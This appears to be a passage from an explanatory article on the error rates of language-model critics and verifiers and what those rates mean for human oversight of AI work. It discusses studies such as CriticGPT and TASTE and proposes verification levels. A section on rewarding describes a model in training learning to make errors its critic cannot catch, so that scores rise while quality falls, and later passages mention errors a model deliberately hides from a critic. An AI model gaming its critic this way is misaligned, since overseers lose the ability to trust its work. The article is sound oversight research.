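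In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) use a mathematical model to show that this holds more generally. The more correlated the members' verdicts on bad items are, the more bad items a committee accepts when acceptance requires a unanimous vote. With perfect correlation, the committee is no better than one member. They then measured the correlation with 28 language models on four tasks. In one task, the models judged grade-school math solutions, half of which had a planted arithmetic error.

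When the same model judged an item again with some randomness, the median correlation between the tendencies behind its verdicts was 1.00, compared with about 0.6 for open models from different families. The judges only approved or rejected each item, and a model that writes a long review may vary more between runs. Still, the result fits the small effect of the eight passes.

Using different models therefore helps, but not as much as the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

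- Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. People disagree on many of these questions, so the exact figures may not apply to proofs.

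*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so pairing the two best critics may catch few errors that one alone would miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, of the combinations it tested, panels mixing frontier and open-weight judges gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

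Another way to make the passes less alike is to change what each one looks at. Naik and colleagues use specialised prompts to change the question, while Huang, Tang and colleagues change the passage being checked. In the best version of this second method, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 300 olympiad proofs, with at most seven checks each, this raised GPT-5-mini's true negative rate from about 68% to 84%, but lowered its true positive rate from 92% to 86%. It also took less compute to catch errors than repeated checks of the whole proof did.

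Huang, Tang and colleagues reread a sample of proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the method had rejected, and found that some of the rejections were right.

| Model | Proofs reread | No real error | Minor slip | Serious error the graders had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

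The researchers were reviewing their own method's output, so they may have judged it generously. But that doesn't easily explain the contrast between the models, since the same people found most of the small Qwen model's objections baseless. Strictness therefore causes fewer false alarms with a strong model than the benchmark scores imply. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, so some of the false alarms that Naik and colleagues counted on that set may also be real errors.

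Requiring every pass to agree also magnifies the effect of technical faults. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system for open problems that required unanimous approval and treated a checker's failure to return a verdict as a rejection. If each of eight checks returned no verdict 2% of the time, the system would reject about 15% of valid proofs through these faults alone. Rerunning the failed check would avoid that.

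## What do these error rates imply for using model critics as oversight?

A model critic with these error rates can help people find flaws they would have missed, but its approval is weak evidence that a piece of work is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the work is flawed, which an overseer usually doesn't know.

Oversight becomes difficult when people can no longer check a model's work themselves. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such work, and one proposal is to have a second model point out the flaws. This relies on criticism being easier to judge than the work itself. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of software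 bugs, which take less effort to confirm than to find. Similarly, a reader who needs an hour to check a whole proof may need only a minute to confirm a counterexample to one lemma.

The reader gets no such help with errors that the critic doesn't mention.

### The share of flawed work

On VerifierBench, the set of advanced proofs described earlier, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9% of valid proofs and rejects 73.3% of flawed ones. If a critic with those rates checked 1,000 proofs, half of them flawed, it would accept about 395 valid proofs and 134 flawed ones, so 25% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 96.4% of valid proofs but rejects only 37.9% of flawed ones, so at its rates 39% of the accepted proofs would be flawed.

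If f is the share of all proofs that are flawed, the general formulas are:

- Flawed share of accepted proofs = f(1 − TNR) / [f(1 − TNR) + (1 − f)TPR]
- Valid share of rejected proofs = (1 − f)(1 − TPR) / [(1 − f)(1 − TPR) + f × TNR]

The table applies them to three different mixes of 1,000 proofs.

| Flawed proofs | Critic | Accepted | Of these, flawed | Rejected | Of these, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
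| 500 | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 528 | 25% | 472 | 22% |
| 500 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 793 | 39% | 207 | 9% |
| 100 | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 737 | 3.6% | 263 | 72% |
| 100 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 930 | 6.7% | 70 | 46% |
| 10 | GPT-5.5-xhigh | 784 | 0.3% | 216 | 97% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 961 | 0.6% | 39 | 90% |

When flaws are rare, nearly all accepted proofs are valid, but mostly because nearly all the proofs were valid to begin with. Most rejections are then false alarms.

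An even mix of valid and flawed proofs is realistic for difficult mathematics. When Kong and colleagues tested how well models write proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 48.9% on doctoral-level problems and gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2%. If GPT-5.5-xhigh checked gpt-oss-120b's proofs with the error rates above, about 94% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed. The true figure would probably be lower, because a weak model's errors are easier to catch. The 3.6% in the table is probably too low for a strong model, because its errors, though fewer, are subtler.

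A rejection from Claude Opus 4.8 multiplies the odds that a proof is flawed by about 10 (37.9 / 3.6), compared with about 3.5 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by only 1.6, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. An overseer should therefore take Claude's objections seriously and give its approval little weight. Neither critic is close to reliable enough to certify a proof. If half of all proofs are flawed, a critic with GPT-5.5-xhigh's TPR would need a TNR of 99.2% to get the flawed share of accepted proofs down to 1%.

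An overseer who doesn't know how many proofs are flawed can estimate it from the critic's acceptance rate:

- f = (TPR − acceptance rate) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 73.7% of the proofs, the formula gives 10%. But if its TPR on these proofs is actually 85%, the answer is 19%. The estimate is only as accurate as the TPR and TNR values used, and measuring those requires a sample of similar work that someone has already checked reliably.

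### Filtering, alerting and rewarding

In filtering, people use whatever the critic accepts and discard the rest, so missed errors matter most. A false alarm wastes one attempt, which matters little if the model can easily write another. But if a model can't solve a problem and submits a new flawed proof after every rejection, a critic that misses 26.7% of flawed proofs will accept one after fewer than four attempts on average. Filtering therefore works worst on problems that are too hard for the model, unless someone limits the number of attempts.

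False alarms matter more when a critic alerts a person, because each one takes up a reviewer's time. The critic still helps, despite the 72% in the table. For the mix with 100 flawed proofs, we can assume that each review takes 90 minutes, the average for a first grading in Hard2Verify, and that reviewers recognise every flaw they read.

| What people read | Proofs read | Flawed proofs found | Hours per flawed proof found |
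|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 263 | 26 | 15 |
| Everything GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects | 263 | 73 | 5.4 |
| Everything Claude Opus 4.8 rejects | 70 | 38 | 2.8 |

With only 100 hours available, the lenient critic is the better choice, even though it misses 62% of the flawed proofs. With 400 hours, the stricter critic finds nearly twice as many flawed proofs as the lenient one. Balanced F1 puts GPT-5.5-xhigh far ahead, but it doesn't reflect how the better choice depends on the hours available.

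Training is the hardest use for a model critic, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the critic accepts. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods that need less and less human judgment, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. They also describe how a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any outside measure stagnates or falls.

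A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of a model's proofs are valid and that the critic has GPT-5.5-xhigh's average error rates. Most of the flawed proofs contain errors that the critic usually catches, but a tenth of them (5% of all proofs) contain a kind it never catches. In each round, the model trains on the accepted proofs and then produces each kind of proof in the proportion in which the critic accepted it. (The split and the training rule are invented.)

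| Rounds of training | Proofs the critic accepts | Proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 50% |
| 2 | 79% | 17% |
| 5 | 84% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 52% |

Training works well at first because it removes the errors that the critic can detect. Proofs with errors it can't detect then become dominant, because the critic accepts all of them but only 78.9% of valid proofs. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

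False alarms contribute to the problem. If the critic accepted every valid proof, the flawed share in this example would settle at about 9% instead of climbing back above half. The table is not a forecast, because real training methods usually limit how far a model can drift, and developers can measure progress separately. It does show why average TNR is a poor guide to a critic's safety as a reward. That safety depends on whether the critic almost always accepts some kind of error that the model can learn to make.

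### Critics that assist human reviewers

Most benchmarks test critics on their own, but two older OpenAI studies tested whether critics help people. In one, Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game.

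People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and reviewers who had the model's help found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. They were also generally better at criticising their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault.

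Saunders and colleagues then compared how well a model recognises that an answer has a flaw with how well the same model describes the flaw. They measured recognition by the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer contained a flaw. They had trained each model on both tasks together, so it should have been able to draw on any flaw it recognised when writing a critique.

They found no clear sign that models' ability to critique flaws caught up with their ability to recognize them as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. A model may therefore raise no serious complaint about work that it would have rated as flawed. An overseer can also ask for the rating with little extra effort. GPT-5 showed a similar gap on Hard2Verify, where it detected more errors than it could locate.

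McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to a more realistic task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They trained a model called CriticGPT in several stages:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote an explanation of each one. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code, including their own explanation.
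3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In one case, CriticGPT caught a security flaw in a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match its bug detection.

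The human reviewers were contractors rather than specialists. They often didn't know a particular software library and tended to write short reviews, so the result doesn't show that the critic would beat an expert in the relevant code. Most of CriticGPT's training bugs also came from the same process as the inserted bugs in the test, which probably helped it catch those bugs.

Models also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones and more trivial complaints. To control the trade-off, the researchers generated 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest value of:

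- Reward model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A higher bonus selects longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. Adjusting the bonus therefore changes the balance between these two errors in written critiques, just as adjusting a cut-off does for numeric scores.

In the teams of people and critics, each contractor edited a critique from CriticGPT, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. The teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people mainly corrected the critic's false alarms and did little about the bugs it had missed. This is encouraging for alerting, where false alarms are the main problem, but less so for work in which one missed error can do serious harm.

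CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code. Huang, Tang and colleagues later found that strong models had also caught errors in mathematics that human graders missed, but they didn't test whether a critic's help makes graders more accurate.

### A weaker verifier choosing among a stronger model's runs

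For oversight, a critic has to be useful even when it is less capable than the model it checks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some of the best evidence that this is possible. They ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, then compared the runs and chose one, which raised the success rate from 83.1% for a single run to 86.5%.

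Kwok and colleagues average the judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one, which separates runs better than an ordinary rating does. A judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 often gives two runs the same number. Suppose it puts a probability of 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 4 for the first run, and 90% and 10% for the second (invented figures). Both runs would get a 5, but their average scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second run ranks higher. Kwok and colleagues also use a 20-point scale, average several judgments, and ask separately about the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors.

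In one task, the agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the faster query's. The failed run never made that comparison on the real database. A judge using a five-point scale gave the two runs the same score in 88 of 100 trials, while the new method ranked the successful run higher in 77 of 100.

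The gain on the whole benchmark is modest. The percentages fit a set of 89 tasks, which would make the improvement three tasks. A perfect choice among the five runs would have reached 92.1%, or eight more tasks than a single run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the same verifier chose among runs by three different models. The chosen runs solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models alone.

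The verifier chose between whole runs and did not have to find the faulty step. Choosing one of five runs is also more forgiving than certifying that a run is correct. When all five succeed or all five fail, the choice doesn't affect the outcome, and when they differ, the verifier only has to prefer a good run to a bad one. It always submits a run, so 13.5% of the chosen runs on Terminal-Bench still failed, and the method didn't identify which ones. The logs probably helped too, since, unlike a proof, they contain error messages and program outputs that GPT-5.5 didn't write.

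Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to track an agent's progress live, which could warn users about failing runs. The rank correlation between step order and the verifier's score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. Scores therefore tend to rise in both, so a rising score alone gives little reassurance that a run is succeeding.

Using the score as a training reward reduced the training steps needed to reach a given accuracy on MATH problems by about 10%. The researchers added it to a reward for the correct final answer, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a model critic is the only source of feedback.

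### Judging work without a right answer

Some of the work that most needs oversight has no answer key and no log that shows whether it succeeded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

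The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs. Another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests doesn't seem to be enough for this task.

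The human figure needs qualification because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgments after discussion, and to 77% after pairs with small score differences were excluded. The models had no such discussion. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that it is fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

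Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. If so, better instructions might raise the score.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model that disagrees with the researchers has poor judgment or is right.

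### How far results from mathematics carry over

Mathematics is in some ways the easiest place to test a critic. Experts mostly agree on what a valid step is, and when they can't, researchers can drop the item, as they did for ProcessBench, whereas an overseer has to judge the difficult cases too. The annotators also usually had a reference solution. Work that people need help to oversee often has none, so it is hard even to measure the critic's error rates. A correct final result wouldn't show that the steps are valid either, since about half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

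The errors in these benchmarks are also mostly accidental or planted by researchers. A good score on accidental errors is weak evidence that a critic can find errors a model deliberately hides from it.

In other ways mathematics is harder than ordinary work. One gap can invalidate a whole proof, whereas a report with a small mistake may still be useful. Software can also be run, and a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Critics may therefore make fewer errors than they do on proofs when a task leaves a record a program can check, but they probably make more on plans, arguments and research proposals, where experts disagree.

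### What each kind of check can certify

Error rates measure how often a verdict is right, but not what it is based on. *Grading the Graders* sorts verdicts by their basis into six "verification autonomy levels".

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own judgment | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The work matches the rules |
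| L2 | Independent facts, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | The property holds and no case is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, for all properties in that domain |
| L5 | A verifier for every possible property | Impossible |

The step from L2 to L3 is the step from checking correctness to checking completeness. In one of the paper's experiments, the right answer to a problem was that *a* can be 0 or 2, and the model proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it works, so the check passes even though the answer is missing 0. More checks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the checker is never given 0. Solving the equation with a program and comparing its solutions with the model's reveals the omission.

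A second language model counts as L0 in this scheme, even if a different company built it, because its errors may have the same causes as those of the model it checks. This rule is stricter than the evidence requires, since models from different families catch some of each other's errors. The levels are not meant to measure reliability. A critic that catches 73% of flawed proofs and one that catches 10% are both L0, so an overseer needs to know a critic's error rates as well as its level.

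Trained verifiers are harder to place. The paper puts one at L2 because its training labels came from known answers, but it puts a fact-checking system lower because the correct labels in the system's benchmark don't support its verdicts on new material. The same reasoning applies to a process reward model, which has no known answer when it judges a new solution, so L0 seems the better place for it too.

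Formal checking reaches L4, but only for the statement given to the checker. If a language model translated the original claim into Lean, the verdict that the translation matches the claim is still at L0, even when the Lean theorem is proved. FaithSieve accepted some translations that did not match the original claim.

The table below compares the main options by these standards.

| Check | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
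|---|---|---|
| Prompted critic | Nothing, but its objections give people something specific to confirm | Errors it tends to miss, and whether its reasons are sound |
| Dedicated verifier | Nothing, but it gives cheap scores for work similar to its training data | Unfamiliar kinds of work and error |
| Formal proof check | That the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
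| Human review | That a named person found the work acceptable, including its aims | Errors the reviewer overlooked, and cases on which experts disagree |

Adding a verifier doesn't always improve the result. *Grading the Graders* tested a system in which a language model split each of 20 mathematics problems into parts and a program checked the parts. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 problems in three runs, while the same model solved all 20 every time without it. The model sometimes split a problem wrongly, and the program then confirmed answers to the wrong questions.

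Only people can decide whether a question was the right one, but their time is limited. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 737 proofs, 27 of them flawed. Finding those 27 by reading all 737, at 90 minutes per proof, would take about 1,100 hours.
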